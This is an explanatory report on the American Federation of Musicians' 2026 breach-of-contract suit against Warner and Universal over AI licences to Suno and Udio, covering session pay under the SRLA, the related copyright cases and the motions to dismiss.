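# The American Federation of Musicians' lawsuit against Warner Music and Universal over AI licensing deals

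## Who is suing whom, and how are session musicians paid?

On June 5, 2026, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union of professional musicians in the United States and Canada, sued Warner Music and Universal Music in a federal court in New York. Warner had settled copyright suits against Suno and Udio, which make AI music generators, and then licensed recordings to them. Universal had done the same with Udio only. According to the AFM's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand*, the record companies did not pay or credit the musicians who worked on those recordings, and refused to tell the union which recordings they had licensed. In a letter to the judge on July 10, Warner Music Group (2026) answered that "no contract entitles AFM members to any portion of AI licensing revenues".

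The contract at issue is the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), a collective bargaining agreement, which means that the union negotiates one set of terms for everyone who does a certain kind of work. According to the American Federation of Musicians' *AFM Rally for AI Protections & Fair Pay* (2026), the union negotiates the SRLA with Sony, Universal, Warner and Hollywood Records, and it covers the terms on which those labels hire musicians to make recordings. Smaller labels can also sign the contract, which binds every company that has signed it (a signatory).

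### The parties

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) says in its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), which replaced the June complaint on July 24, that it is the largest organisation in the world representing musicians and that it represents tens of thousands of them. Under the SRLA, the signatories recognise the union as the only bargaining representative of the musicians the contract covers.

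The union first sued the parent company, Warner Music Group Corp., which objected that it was a holding company that had never signed the SRLA and owned no copyrights. The AFM then replaced it with two of the group's labels, Warner Records and Atlantic Recording Corp., according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. The July 10 letter therefore came from a company that is no longer a defendant, although its arguments about the contract don't depend on which Warner company makes them.

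Universal Music Group, Inc. has been a defendant from the start. The AFM describes it as the world's largest recording company and music distributor. Sony, the third major record company, also bargains over the SRLA, but it has not settled with either AI company, and the union has not sued it.

Suno and Udio, neither of which is a defendant, run subscription services that generate a finished track from a user's description of the music. Suno announced a $400 million funding round at a $5.4 billion valuation two days before the union went to court, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music*. Universal is still in dispute with Suno, and Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony brought a new suit in September over Suno's v6 models. The AFM's pleadings often refer to "Defendants"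 licensing to "Suno and Udio" together, but the union can point to only one existing licence from Universal, the one with Udio.

### Session musicians, royalty artists and copyright

A session musician works on a recording at union rates without a royalty contract. The SRLA's definition of "musician" includes instrumentalists, the group's leader, the contractor, arrangers, orchestrators, copyists who write out the parts, and anyone who uses a computer or synthesizer to produce the music.

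A royalty artist is the singer or band whose record it is. The American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet*, a guide for players, defines a royalty artist as one with a signed label deal that pays at least 3% of the suggested retail price of records sold. The artist also earns a union session fee for each song, which the label may fold into the advance. If the record sells for forty years, the royalty artist may keep earning income under a personal contract, while the cellist on the same track relies on the SRLA.

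Neither arrangement by itself makes a player a copyright owner. A recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and AFM contracts don't cover the composition. In the packet, the union advises players that their employer should be whoever owns and controls the copyright in the recording, usually the label. The label can therefore sue an AI company for infringement if it copies the track without permission, as Universal, Warner and others did against Suno and Udio in June 2024. The label also collects the fee if it licenses the track.

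Warner Music Group says in a footnote that AFM members hold no copyright in the recordings, so any right to payment is "purely contractual". The union's own pleading alleges that the defendants own or exclusively control the copyrights, so ownership is not in dispute. The musicians are suing under a labour contract because they have no copyright to sue under.

### What one session pays

A label that hires a violinist for a standard three-hour session pays a wage of $488.29 and may record at most 15 minutes of music. It also pays 14.09% of the wage, or $68.80, into the musicians' pension fund and makes a $30 health contribution, for a total of $587.09. These rates took effect in February 2025. The AFM and the labels extended the contract to July 31, 2026, and the rates stay in force after that until the two sides ratify an increase.

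Many adjustments apply. The leader earns double, and a player who switches between two instruments, such as flute and saxophone, earns 20% more. Each half-hour of overtime adds $162.76. On a low-budget project that the union has approved in advance, the three-hour wage drops to $274.32.

After the session, somebody fills in a report form, the B-4, with the players' names, their hours and the track titles. The form serves as the invoice, and the label has 15 business days to pay. The union tells its members that the track titles are also "crucial to determine who may be owed future payments", because later payments have to go to the musicians who played on those tracks. The union can't match payments to musicians if it doesn't know which recordings a label has licensed, which is one practical reason the AFM is suing over information as well as money.

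The session fee does not depend on how well the song does. Later income reaches musicians in several ways, most of which are not payments from the label to the player. The descriptions below follow the union's musician packet and its companion for employers, the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet*.

| What happens to the recording | What follows under the SRLA | Where the money goes |
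|---|---|---|
| People buy it as a download | A small percentage of sales | Special Payments Fund |
| People buy it on CD or vinyl | A small percentage of sales | Special Payments Fund and Music Performance Trust Fund |
| People stream it on demand | A small percentage of streaming revenue | Funds; for labels other than the majors, the pension fund |
| The label reissues it unchanged on a "best of" album | No new session payment | Sales of the album still feed the funds |
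| The label licenses it for a mobile app | 3% of the licence fee | Generally a mix of the pension fund and the two other funds |
| The label licenses it for a US commercial | Full payment at the rates of the union's commercials contract, with pension | Every musician who worked on the track |

The labels finance both the Special Payments Fund and the Music Performance Trust Fund. The Special Payments Fund makes yearly payments to musicians who have played on SRLA sessions. The Music Performance Trust Fund pays musicians to give free public concerts, and those musicians did not necessarily play on the records that earned the money.

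The lawsuit depends on the last row of the table. A commercial is a "new use", meaning a purpose that the SRLA does not itself cover, and the label must normally pay the players as if they had recorded the music for that purpose. The violinist is paid again even if the advertiser uses a version without the strings, because everyone who worked on the recording is owed the payment. The AFM argues that an AI licence is also a new use. The labels reply that the payment for a new use is set by another AFM contract, and that no AFM contract covers AI.

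### What training on recordings means

A generative music model is a computer program that turns a written request into sound. Its output depends on a very large set of internal numbers, which are set during training. Designs vary, but a developer generally gathers recordings, often with text describing each one, and has the program predict sound it has not been shown, such as the next moment of a track or a clean version of a passage to which the developer has added noise. A training procedure measures how far each prediction was from the real recording and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next one better. After enough rounds on enough music, the numbers reflect many patterns, such as how a shuffle rhythm goes or what a horn section tends to do behind a singer. The user's text steers the model towards some of those patterns and away from others.

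The finished model can run without the original files, but its output can still closely resemble them. In the copyright suits, the labels said a prompt for 1950s rock and roll with an energetic male singer and guitarist yielded 29 outputs evoking Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". They gave similar examples for James Brown and Michael Jackson. The AFM now repeats these examples against the same companies.

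AI training also uses far more recordings than the licences session musicians are used to. When an advertising agency picks one song, the label can look up who played on it. In their case against Suno, the record companies first listed 560 recordings, then learned from Suno's evidence that it had used "millions" of theirs, and in May 2026 asked to add 61,026 works. That copying took place before any licence existed, so we can't tell from these figures how many recordings the licences cover or how many of those came from union sessions. The American Federation of Musicians alleges that thousands did. That seems likely enough given the size of the catalogues, but the union is inferring it and has no list.

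Besides training, the union's claim covers the use of recordings to generate new tracks on request and the continued commercial use of models, including later versions, that developers built from recordings they had already copied.

### The claim, and what the union wants

Section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act, a 1947 federal law, allows unions and employers to sue each other in federal court for breaking a labour contract. Many labour contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator, but the SRLA has no grievance and arbitration procedure, so a disagreement about what it means goes to a judge. Record companies have faced such suits before. The Board of Trustees of the Pension Fund (2015), acting for the musicians' pension plan, sued Atlantic, Hollywood Records, Sony, Universal and Warner under Section 301 and federal pension law.

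The defendants have filed motions to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case at the start because the complaint, even if every fact in it is true, describes nothing the law would remedy. The judge does not weigh evidence at this stage, so the decision in a contract case depends largely on whether the plaintiff's reading of the contract is reasonable. The AFM argues that the new-use clause is "reasonably susceptible to more than one interpretation" and that it needs only a plausible reading for now, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*.

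If the union's case survives the motion, it can proceed to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents. Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, pointed out in mid-September, while the motions were still pending, that this could force the labels to disclose the AI licences. The AFM has not seen them. It draws on press releases and news reports, and pleads most of its allegations about the licences' terms "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but lacks first-hand knowledge.

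The AFM makes a single claim, breach of a labour contract. It alleges that the labels did not pay the musicians and did not give the union the information the SRLA requires. It asks the court to declare that each failure violated the contract. It also seeks damages on behalf of the musicians, in an amount to be determined at trial, plus interest, legal fees and costs, and has demanded a jury.

The union does not ask for a specific sum. It also does not ask the court to cancel the licences or to stop Suno and Udio from training on the recordings, so a complete victory would leave the AI deals in place and change who shares in the proceeds. The complaint mentions credit in its first paragraph but not at the end. Neither declaration mentions it, and the union's closest demand is for the names of the artists on each licensed recording.

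## What did Warner and Universal agree with Suno and Udio?

### The 2024 copyright suits

The deals came out of lawsuits that Universal, Sony and Warner filed on June 24, 2024, against Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. The labels alleged that both companies had copied vast numbers of recordings without permission and trained their models on them. They asked the courts to rule that this was infringement, forbid further infringement and award damages of up to $150,000 per song, according to *Major American Music Labels Sue Generative AI Music Platforms* (2024), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

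Both products were new at the time. Udio, which former Google DeepMind researchers co-founded, had opened to the public in April 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio's licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. The press coverage that Suno (2025) lists on its website starts in December 2023. These dates are consistent with Warner's claim that no such platforms existed in March 2023, at least for products the public could use. They don't show when either company started or began collecting recordings.

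Suno would not say what it had trained on, so the labels named 560 recordings as examples and pointed to what its product could generate. Besides the Chuck Berry, James Brown and Michael Jackson imitations, the American Federation of Musicians cites test prompts that produced songs closely resembling "Rock Around the Clock", "Great Balls of Fire" and the Beach Boys' "I Get Around". Four of the six phrases in the Chuck Berry prompt name a style that a whole band plays, such as rockabilly or 12-bar blues, and the other two describe the singer.

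The labels also warned that AI tracks risked "overrunning the market for human-made sound recordings" and would dilute the royalty pools that pay artists. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to what people listen to, so each play of an AI track slightly reduces everyone else's share. The union now quotes these warnings against the labels and adds a figure from the streaming service Deezer, which said in April 2026 that it was receiving almost 75,000 AI tracks a day, about 44% of its uploads. That figure doesn't show how often people play AI music or how much royalty money has moved.

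Udio's main defence was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In an October 2025 court filing, Uncharted Labs (2025), the company behind Udio, cited two California rulings in favour of AI developers that had trained on copyrighted text. The labels had just added a second claim, that Udio bypassed YouTube's barriers to downloading. Udio called this an attempt to avoid the fair use question, because fair use is presumptively not a defence to such a claim. No court had decided either issue when the settlements began.

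### Universal and Udio

Universal and Udio announced a settlement and a set of licences on October 29, 2025. Universal Music Group (2025) called the settlement "compensatory", which implies that Udio paid something for past copying. The licences are separate agreements and cover recordings and compositions. Udio would use them to build a subscription service, due in 2026, with models trained on "authorized and licensed music". Subscribers would be able to customise, stream and share songs on Udio's platform.

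In the meantime, Udio kept its existing product running as a "walled garden" that songs can't leave. It stopped users from downloading songs they had made, which set off a huge backlash, according to The Republic's *Warner Music and AI startup Udio settle copyright battle*.

Universal promised its artists and songwriters "further revenue opportunities" on top of the settlement. It gave no amount, percentage or method for dividing the money. Universal also did not mention an opt-in for artists in its announcement, although Udio has since described one for the planned service.

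### Warner and Udio

Warner's agreement with Udio followed on November 19. Warner Music Group (2025) announced that the agreement resolved the companies' litigation, but did not mention compensation for the past. Like Universal's, the licence covers recordings and compositions and is meant to supply models for a service launching in 2026.

Warner was more specific about the product. Users would make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices of artists and the compositions of songwriters "who choose to participate", and those artists and songwriters would be "credited and paid". This is the only one of the three announcements that promises credit, but it does not mention the other people who played on the records. The companies gave no financial details.

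### Warner and Suno

Six days later Warner also settled with Suno. According to Warner Music Group (2025), Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and retire its old ones. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner. Free users would no longer be able to download songs, while paying users would get a monthly download allowance and could buy more.

Users can still download songs from Suno, which tells paying subscribers that they own what they generate. Universal has instead pressed for services that keep generated songs on the platform. The union argues that the labels now permit exactly what they warned about in 2024. That argument fits Warner's deal with Suno much better than either deal with Udio, because a Suno track can go on a streaming service and compete with human recordings. The AFM's amended complaint also says that Udio lets users market AI tracks on services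 like Spotify, but it cites the labels' own complaint from before the settlement, when Udio still allowed downloads.

Suno released the promised models, called v6, on September 9, 2026. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026) that Suno had trained them "entirely from scratch" on different data from that used for its earlier models. The data included music licensed from partners and users' preferences between pairs of generated songs, but nothing from Universal or Sony. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that the licensed music came from Warner and v6 also drew on technical lessons from the earlier models.

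Suno has since confirmed that it trained on Warner recordings, which helps the union, because in July the AFM could allege only on information and belief that the licences allowed this. But the AFM also alleges that newer models descend from those Suno built by copying without permission. If Brody is right, that is at most indirectly true of v6, which hurts the union's case. Universal and Sony dispute Suno's account and argue that it found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, Campbell reported.

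### The money

None of the companies has published the settlement sums, licence fees, revenue shares or list of recordings. The AFM alleges that the labels received "significant compensation" and that the licences also authorise past training. The first allegation is plausible, and Universal's own wording supports it in Udio's case. The announcements do not mention retroactive licences, so the second is a guess until somebody produces the contracts.

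Discussing v6, Brody declined to give financial terms but said that Suno would share part of its revenue with its partners from launch day, and that "those rightsholders are responsible for figuring out how to distribute that capital". Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that the company's artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Suno therefore pays Warner, which decides how to divide the money. Kyncl's note, as reported, does not include session musicians, and in the record business "artists" usually means royalty artists.

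Suno is also much larger than Udio. Its subscriptions were bringing in more than $300 million a year as of February 2026. *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* (Hu, 2026) reports that Udio's most popular tracks got only around 100 plays a month after it became a closed platform, while Suno's regularly passed 200,000. If these figures are any guide, most of the continuing revenue at stake in the union's suit comes from Warner's licence with Suno. Universal has no licence with Suno, and its income from Udio may so far consist mainly of the settlement and any fixed fees.

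### What artists can opt in to

Warner said that artists and songwriters would have full control over whether Suno uses their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs. That list does not include sound recordings. Suno's chief executive made the same distinction when he announced the deal. In *A new chapter in music creation*, Shulman (2025) described a new generation of models built on "high-quality licensed music" separately from features based on artists who opt in.

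The v6 launch made the distinction between training and the opt-in products clearer. Brody described the opt-in products as a second phase, still to come. For training, he said, Warner had "basically figured out which music to hand over". Warner therefore has, or could put together, a list of the recordings it supplied, which is the information the AFM says it can't get. Warner may have asked some artists before handing over their records, or their individual contracts may have required it to, but neither company has said so.

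If a singer at Warner doesn't opt in, Suno can't offer users that singer's voice, but Warner may still have supplied the singer's record for training, including the string section that plays on it. If the singer opts in, the strings may become part of a remix. The string players aren't asked in either case, because the opt-in covers only what identifies a star or belongs to a songwriter, and a session musician's playing does neither.

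The new-use clause in the musicians' contract, as the AFM quotes it, does not require the label to ask the players' permission, so even a win for the AFM would not give the players a veto.

### Starstruck

Udio's licensed service is a mobile app called Starstruck. Cherie Hu, who runs the music-technology research firm Water & Music, described it in May 2026 from a recording of a private webinar at which Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, had demonstrated it. Users pay a subscription and must always pick a particular artist and song. They then work in one of four modes:

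- Cover produces a version of an existing song in another artist's style, with the original words and music.
- Reimagine keeps the words but generates a new composition to go with them.
- Remix changes the genre or style of an existing recording, for example by turning a country track into reggae.
- Create lets users write their own lyrics for a chosen artist's voice, within limits on topic and language.

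Artists and songwriters opt in through their labels and publishers, and they and the rights holders earn royalties each time a user creates something. Users can't export the result and don't own it. Sanchez said the recording would belong to the participating artist's rights holder, which will often be the label. A label could then own a new recording derived from one on which session musicians played.

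Remix is the mode that most plainly reuses those musicians' work, since it starts from an existing recording. Paying them for it would also be fairly easy. The user names the song, so Udio can count how often people choose it, and the label can look up the session report.

Udio can't do the same for training. An audience member asked whether it could tell which works in the training data had influenced a given output, apart from the song the user picked. According to Hu, Sanchez essentially said no, and added that such tracing might be impossible with current models. For now, then, musicians can't be paid according to their influence on each output, but they could still be paid for each recording in the training set, because that requires only a list of the recordings.

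Starstruck does not seem to have launched. Udio and its partners promised to launch a service in 2026, and Hu reported that the app would arrive "later this year". In September, Kyncl still listed Udio among the partners whose AI platforms had yet to launch. As of early December, there has been no news of a release.

### Other AI licences

Universal and Warner have both signed further AI deals. In May 2026 Universal agreed to let Spotify offer AI covers and remixes of its songs as a paid extra. On September 10 it signed a multi-year licence with the AI audio company ElevenLabs (2026) for a remix platform that will use only music by artists who opt in. Universal also has licensing deals with Nvidia and Klay, an AI streaming startup, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

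ETCentric's *WMG Resolves Litigation with Udio in a Big Week for AI Music* (2025) reports that Warner reached an agreement with Klay in November 2025, the same week as the other major labels. Kyncl also lists Spotify and Stability AI, which makes image and audio generators, among the partners that will launch AI products. It isn't clear how many of these agreements allow training on recordings. The AFM's claim concerns Suno and Udio, but its complaint also mentions future arrangements between Universal and "similar AI music services". A ruling in the union's favour would give it a basis for asking about all of these agreements.

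### Where the copyright cases stand

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and Sony is still suing Udio. In both cases the labels gained access to training data and then tried to add many more recordings to the lawsuit. In Suno's data they found 61,026 additional recordings by audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from its sound. Suno objected that the labels had waited too long and that adding the recordings would delay a ruling on fair use, according to Loudest's *Suno Urges Court To Block UMG And Sony's Bid*. The labels blamed Suno for being slow to provide the data.

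According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused on August 18 to let Universal and Sony add the recordings to their existing suit against Suno. He suggested a separate suit, which they filed a month later over 60,202 of the recordings. He also let the labels bring a YouTube claim like the one against Udio. Suno has admitted that it used a downloading program to take training audio from YouTube, but it disputes that this was unlawful.

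Sony did the same against Udio. CMU's *Judge should block major label attempts to expand track lists* (2026) reported that Sony had tried to expand its list from 333 tracks to more than 30,000. After the judge refused, Sony filed a second suit in July.

| Case | Plaintiffs | Recordings | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno, filed June 2024 | Universal and Sony | 560 | Motions that could decide the case are due June 22, 2027 |
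| Suno, filed September 2026 | Universal and Sony | 60,202 | Suno has asked the judge to pause it until he rules on fair use in the first case |
| Udio, filed June 2024 | Sony | 333 | Udio must hand over a sample of its users' prompts and the resulting tracks by December 18, 2026 |
| Udio, filed July 2026 | Sony | Thousands | Pending separately from the first case |

PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives the dates in the Suno cases, and Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports the order to Udio.

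The number of recordings matters mostly because it affects the damages. At the maximum of $150,000 each, 560 recordings come to $84 million, while the 61,026 would have taken the total past $9.1 billion, the trade publication CMU (2026) calculated. The second suit restores nearly all of that potential total, at about $9 billion.

Suno is also in court with other owners of music rights. It lost a copyright case in Munich on July 31 to GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, and faces claims from similar societies in Denmark and Canada. The publisher Round Hill Music is also suing Suno and says the case could be worth $1 billion or more.

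A fair use ruling would affect how much the labels can charge for AI licences. Udio relies in part on a ruling in a case against Anthropic, where the judge gave weight to the model's output not resembling the books it was trained on. The labels argue that music is different because the outputs compete with the recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. If they lose, an AI company that obtains recordings lawfully may not need a licence to train on them, which would leave less licensing money for session musicians to claim a share of. On the current schedule, Judge Saylor is unlikely to decide the question before the second half of 2027.

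## What did Warner ask the court to do, and what has happened since?

### The July 10 letter

On July 10, 2026, five weeks after the union sued, Warner's lawyers filed a three-page letter to Judge Edgardo Ramos, who is hearing the case. In it, Warner Music Group (2026) formally requested only a conference with the judge before it filed a motion to dismiss, and a pause in discovery until he decided that motion. Most of the letter argues for dismissal, and Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit* presented it as a request for one. Different Warner companies filed the motion itself in August.

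Many judges in the Southern District of New York expect a letter like this before a motion. The letter gives the other side a chance to fix a defect without a full round of briefs, as happened when Warner objected to being the defendant.

Warner gave five grounds for dismissal:

- **Wrong defendant.** Warner Music Group Corp. had not signed the SRLA and had no licences with Suno or Udio.
- **No price.** The new-use clause only points to other AFM agreements, and none of them covers AI licences.
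- **No injury.** Musicians with no contractual right to AI revenue have lost nothing, so the union has no standing to sue.
- **Bargaining.** A court that set an AI rate would be writing terms that the union and the labels are still negotiating.
- **No duty of notice.** A label has to tell the union about a new use only if another AFM agreement sets a price for it.

Warner added in footnotes that the union has no contractual right to settlement money either, and complained that the case against it rested on "information and belief". Universal had sent the judge its own letter on July 7, also arguing that the new-use clause applies only where another AFM agreement sets a rate.

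Unlike the arguments about price, bargaining and notice, Warner's objection that the union had sued the wrong company does not depend on what the contract means. Warner could have won on that objection even if the union was right about everything else.

### The wrong defendant

A labour contract normally binds the companies that sign it. Warner Music Group Corp. is a holding company that owns record labels but is not one itself. US law generally treats a parent and its subsidiaries as separate, so a parent doesn't take on a subsidiary's contracts just by owning it. Warner pointed out that the SRLA lists two of its labels, Warner Brothers Records and Atlantic Recording Corp., as signatories.

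The union's decision to sue the parent was understandable, because Warner Music Group had announced both AI deals under its own name and the union had not seen the contracts. Warner said that the parent was not a plaintiff in the copyright suits against Suno and Udio "and thus does not have licenses" with them. This part of its reasoning was odd, since a company can license recordings to someone it has never sued. Still, the missing signature was a serious problem for the union.

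The AFM amended its complaint instead of contesting this, Music Business Worldwide reported. The new version names Atlantic and Warner Records, Inc. (called Warner Bros. Records until 2019). The union alleges that both labels have signed the SRLA and were among the companies that sued Suno and Udio in 2024. If so, the labels can't rely on their parent company's explanation for having no licences.

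Little else in the complaint seems to have changed. In July, Warner cited three of its paragraphs by number. The paragraph from the introduction still has the same number, and the two that come after the list of parties are now each numbered two higher. Adding a second Warner company to that list would explain the shift.

The union still doesn't know which Warner company signed the AI licences. If neither Warner Records nor Atlantic signed them, the two labels could argue that they had not put any recordings to a new use themselves. That argument would be weak if the labels own the recordings, because whoever licensed the recordings must have had the labels' authority to do so.

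Universal might have been able to raise a similar objection. The AFM is suing Universal Music Group, Inc., which the union says is a signatory, but UMG Recordings, Inc. is the company that sued Suno and Udio. Press accounts of Universal's motion don't mention such an objection.

### Standing

Federal courts in the United States can decide only real disputes between parties with something at stake. A plaintiff must therefore show that it has standing, meaning that it has suffered an injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The injury must be concrete, affect the plaintiff in particular, and either have happened already or be imminent.

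Warner took that test from two Supreme Court cases. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), members of a conservation group said they hoped to travel abroad again someday to see endangered animals, and the Court held that this was too vague to count as an imminent injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a website for publishing false details about him, and the Court sent the case back because the appeals court had not properly considered whether the errors did him any concrete harm. In both cases, the defendant might have broken the law without doing the plaintiff any real harm.

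A claim for unpaid wages is different because it alleges a concrete loss. If a label owes a cellist $500 and doesn't pay, she is $500 worse off. Warner argued that it owes no such money. Because no contract entitles AFM members to AI revenue, it said, they "have not been deprived of anything" and remain free to negotiate for such payments in future.

This argument assumes Warner is right about the contract, which is what the lawsuit is supposed to decide. If the AFM's reading is correct, the musicians have been injured because they haven't received money they were owed. If its reading is wrong, the union loses because it has no valid claim, and the judge doesn't need to rely on the law of standing.

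The case law is against Warner here. The Supreme Court held in *Warth v. Seldin* (1975) that standing "in no way depends on the merits" of the plaintiff's claim that the defendant acted illegally. The Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Ramos, applied the same distinction to a contract in *SM Kids v. Google* (2020). SM Kids sued to enforce an old trademark settlement with Google, and Google argued that SM Kids had never validly acquired any rights under it. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The Second Circuit revived it because whether SM Kids held those rights was a question about the merits, not the court's power to hear the case.

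Warner also argued, more narrowly, that the union had not identified any musician who was owed a specific sum and had described only hypothetical future revenue. The AFM can't easily name the musicians because it doesn't know which recordings the labels licensed. On future revenue, Warner quoted the union's statement that the labels "will earn further revenue on an ongoing basis", but in the amended complaint the same sentence also alleges that they have already received "significant compensation" for past infringement. Warner acknowledged in a footnote that the union might be seeking a share of that settlement money.

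The union also doesn't have to rely only on its members' losses, because it is a party to the SRLA and alleges that the labels withheld information they had promised to give it. Warner's argument about injury deals only with money. Section 301 expressly lets a union sue on behalf of the employees it represents, so individual players don't have to join the case.

Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026), which covers the union's July letters to the court, doesn't mention a reply on standing, and neither does press coverage of the union's September brief. Universal also seems not to have raised standing. Its lawyers asked for dismissal under Rule 12(b)(6), the rule for complaints that state no valid claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*, while a challenge to standing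 normally comes under Rule 12(b)(1).

That choice makes sense for Universal. A dismissal for lack of standing would not settle what the contract means, and the union could sue again. A ruling that the SRLA requires no payment for AI licences would be worth much more to the labels. Judge Ramos must check that the union has standing even if no one raises the issue, but this objection is unlikely to decide the case.

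### What can a union plead about secret contracts?

Warner's objection to allegations made on "information and belief" is more reasonable than its argument about standing. A plaintiff in federal court must allege enough facts to make its claim plausible, and stating a belief doesn't make up for missing facts. Warner cited *Citizens United v. Schneiderman* (2018), a dispute over whether New York could require charities to disclose their donors. The Second Circuit held that a litigant can't "merely plop" the phrase "information and belief" in front of a conclusory allegation to make it sufficient.

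The same court is more lenient when the defendant has the missing facts. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), it held that a plaintiff may plead on information and belief if the facts are "peculiarly within the possession and control of the defendant", or if other facts make the inference plausible. The plaintiffs were record companies pursuing anonymous file-sharers. One file-sharer tried to block a subpoena for their identity, arguing in part that the companies had pleaded too much on information and belief, but the court ruled for the companies.

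The AFM's position is similar to theirs. It has not seen the AI licences, which the labels and the AI companies keep confidential. It says the SRLA obliges the labels to provide most of the information it lacks, such as the names of the recordings and artists and the dates of the licences. If a union had to see a licence before it could sue over it, a label could avoid such suits by keeping its licences secret.

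Warner said that "all of the material allegations" against it were made on information and belief. That isn't true of the amended complaint, at least. There, the union states without qualification that the labels have paid the musicians nothing for AI use and have not told the union which recordings they licensed. The union is in a good position to know both, since its members would have received the money and it would have received the notices.

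The union's drafting is uneven elsewhere. The union pleads "on information and belief" that Universal and Warner settled with Udio, although both companies had announced this in press releases. Near the end, it states as fact that the labels licensed "a substantial part of their catalogs", although it had earlier made much the same claim only on information and belief. In one paragraph it alleges that "Universal and Udio" will receive further income from the licences, presumably meaning Universal and Warner.

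None of this should matter much if the central allegations hold up. The union has to show it is plausible that the labels licensed recordings for AI use and that some of those recordings came from SRLA sessions. The companies' announcements support the first point, which has been hard to dispute since Suno confirmed in September, after the complaint was filed, that it trained v6 on Warner's music. The second point is a reasonable inference, because the new-use clause covers records made under any SRLA since January 1954, and Atlantic and Warner Records are two of the best-known American labels of that period. If the union is right about the contract, a single covered recording would be enough for a breach, and the number of recordings would affect only the damages.

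The union could also lose its claim that the licences cover past training and still have a case about the licences for new models.

In its letter, Warner did not deny that its labels had licensed recordings to AI companies. When it asked to pause discovery, it even warned that the union would seek "sensitive AI licensing negotiations and terms".

### The conference and the pause in discovery

Judge Ramos held the conference on July 21. Most of the discussion was about whether the SRLA already requires payment for AI use or leaves it to negotiation. He let the union amend its complaint and let both record companies file motions to dismiss the new version. He also encouraged the two sides to keep bargaining.

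Warner also got the pause in discovery it wanted. A motion to dismiss doesn't automatically stop discovery in this court, so judges generally consider how strong the motion looks, how much work discovery would involve, and whether waiting would harm the other side. Warner argued that the union's case had "substantial threshold defects", that its discovery requests would be broad and burdensome, and that a delay would not harm the union.

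Pausing discovery was sensible in one respect, because the judge can interpret the new-use clause without knowing what Suno pays Warner, and if the labels win on that point, nobody will need the licences for this case. But Warner's claim that the delay does the union no harm is too strong. Interest can compensate the musicians for late payment if they eventually win, but in the meantime the union is trying to negotiate a price for AI use without having seen what AI companies pay the labels.

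On July 27, six days after the conference, the AFM tried another way of getting information by filing a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to bargain collectively. The NLRB's case page, *Warner Records, Inc., Atlantic Recording Corp., Sony Music Entertainment, UMG Recordings, Inc* (2026), lists the allegation as "Refusal to Furnish Information". US labour law requires an employer to give a union the relevant information it needs to bargain or to enforce a contract.

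The public entry for the charge does not identify the information the union requested. The timing suggests a connection with the AI licences, but the charge also names Capitol Records, Hollywood Records and Sony, and Sony has no licence with Suno or Udio, so the union may have asked for broader information for the contract talks. The case was still open at the end of August. If the agency took up the charge and won, it could order the labels to hand over information while discovery in the lawsuit remained on hold.

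### The motions to dismiss

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 5 | The AFM sues Warner Music Group Corp. and Universal Music Group, Inc. |
| July 7 | Universal asks for a conference before a motion to dismiss |
| July 10 | Warner asks for a conference and a pause in discovery |
| July 21 | Judge Ramos holds the conference |
| July 24 | The AFM files its amended complaint, with Warner Records and Atlantic in place of their parent |
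| July 27 | The AFM files its charge with the NLRB |
| August 5 | Universal files its motion to dismiss |
| August 14 | Warner Records and Atlantic file theirs |
| September 4 | The AFM files its opposition to both motions |
| September 11 | Deadline for the labels' replies |

Universal filed nine days before its deadline. Its lawyers argued that the SRLA "forecloses AFM's sole claim as a matter of law", relying on the same reading of the new-use clause as in the July letter.

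The biggest change since the July letter is that the Warner labels can't use the parent company's objection. They signed the SRLA, so they have to defend their reading of it. Press reports give the date of their motion but don't describe its arguments, and it isn't clear whether the labels kept the objection about standing.

The AFM's case has developed more. In its July letters, the AFM argued that the new-use clause covers every new use, whether or not another agreement sets a rate, and that a judge shouldn't dismiss a case that depends on an ambiguous clause. It also suggested that existing rates could apply if AI-generated music ended up on streaming services or in videos. By September, it had added an argument based on the SRLA's terms for sampling and was quoting the judge's questions from the July conference, Music Business Worldwide reported.

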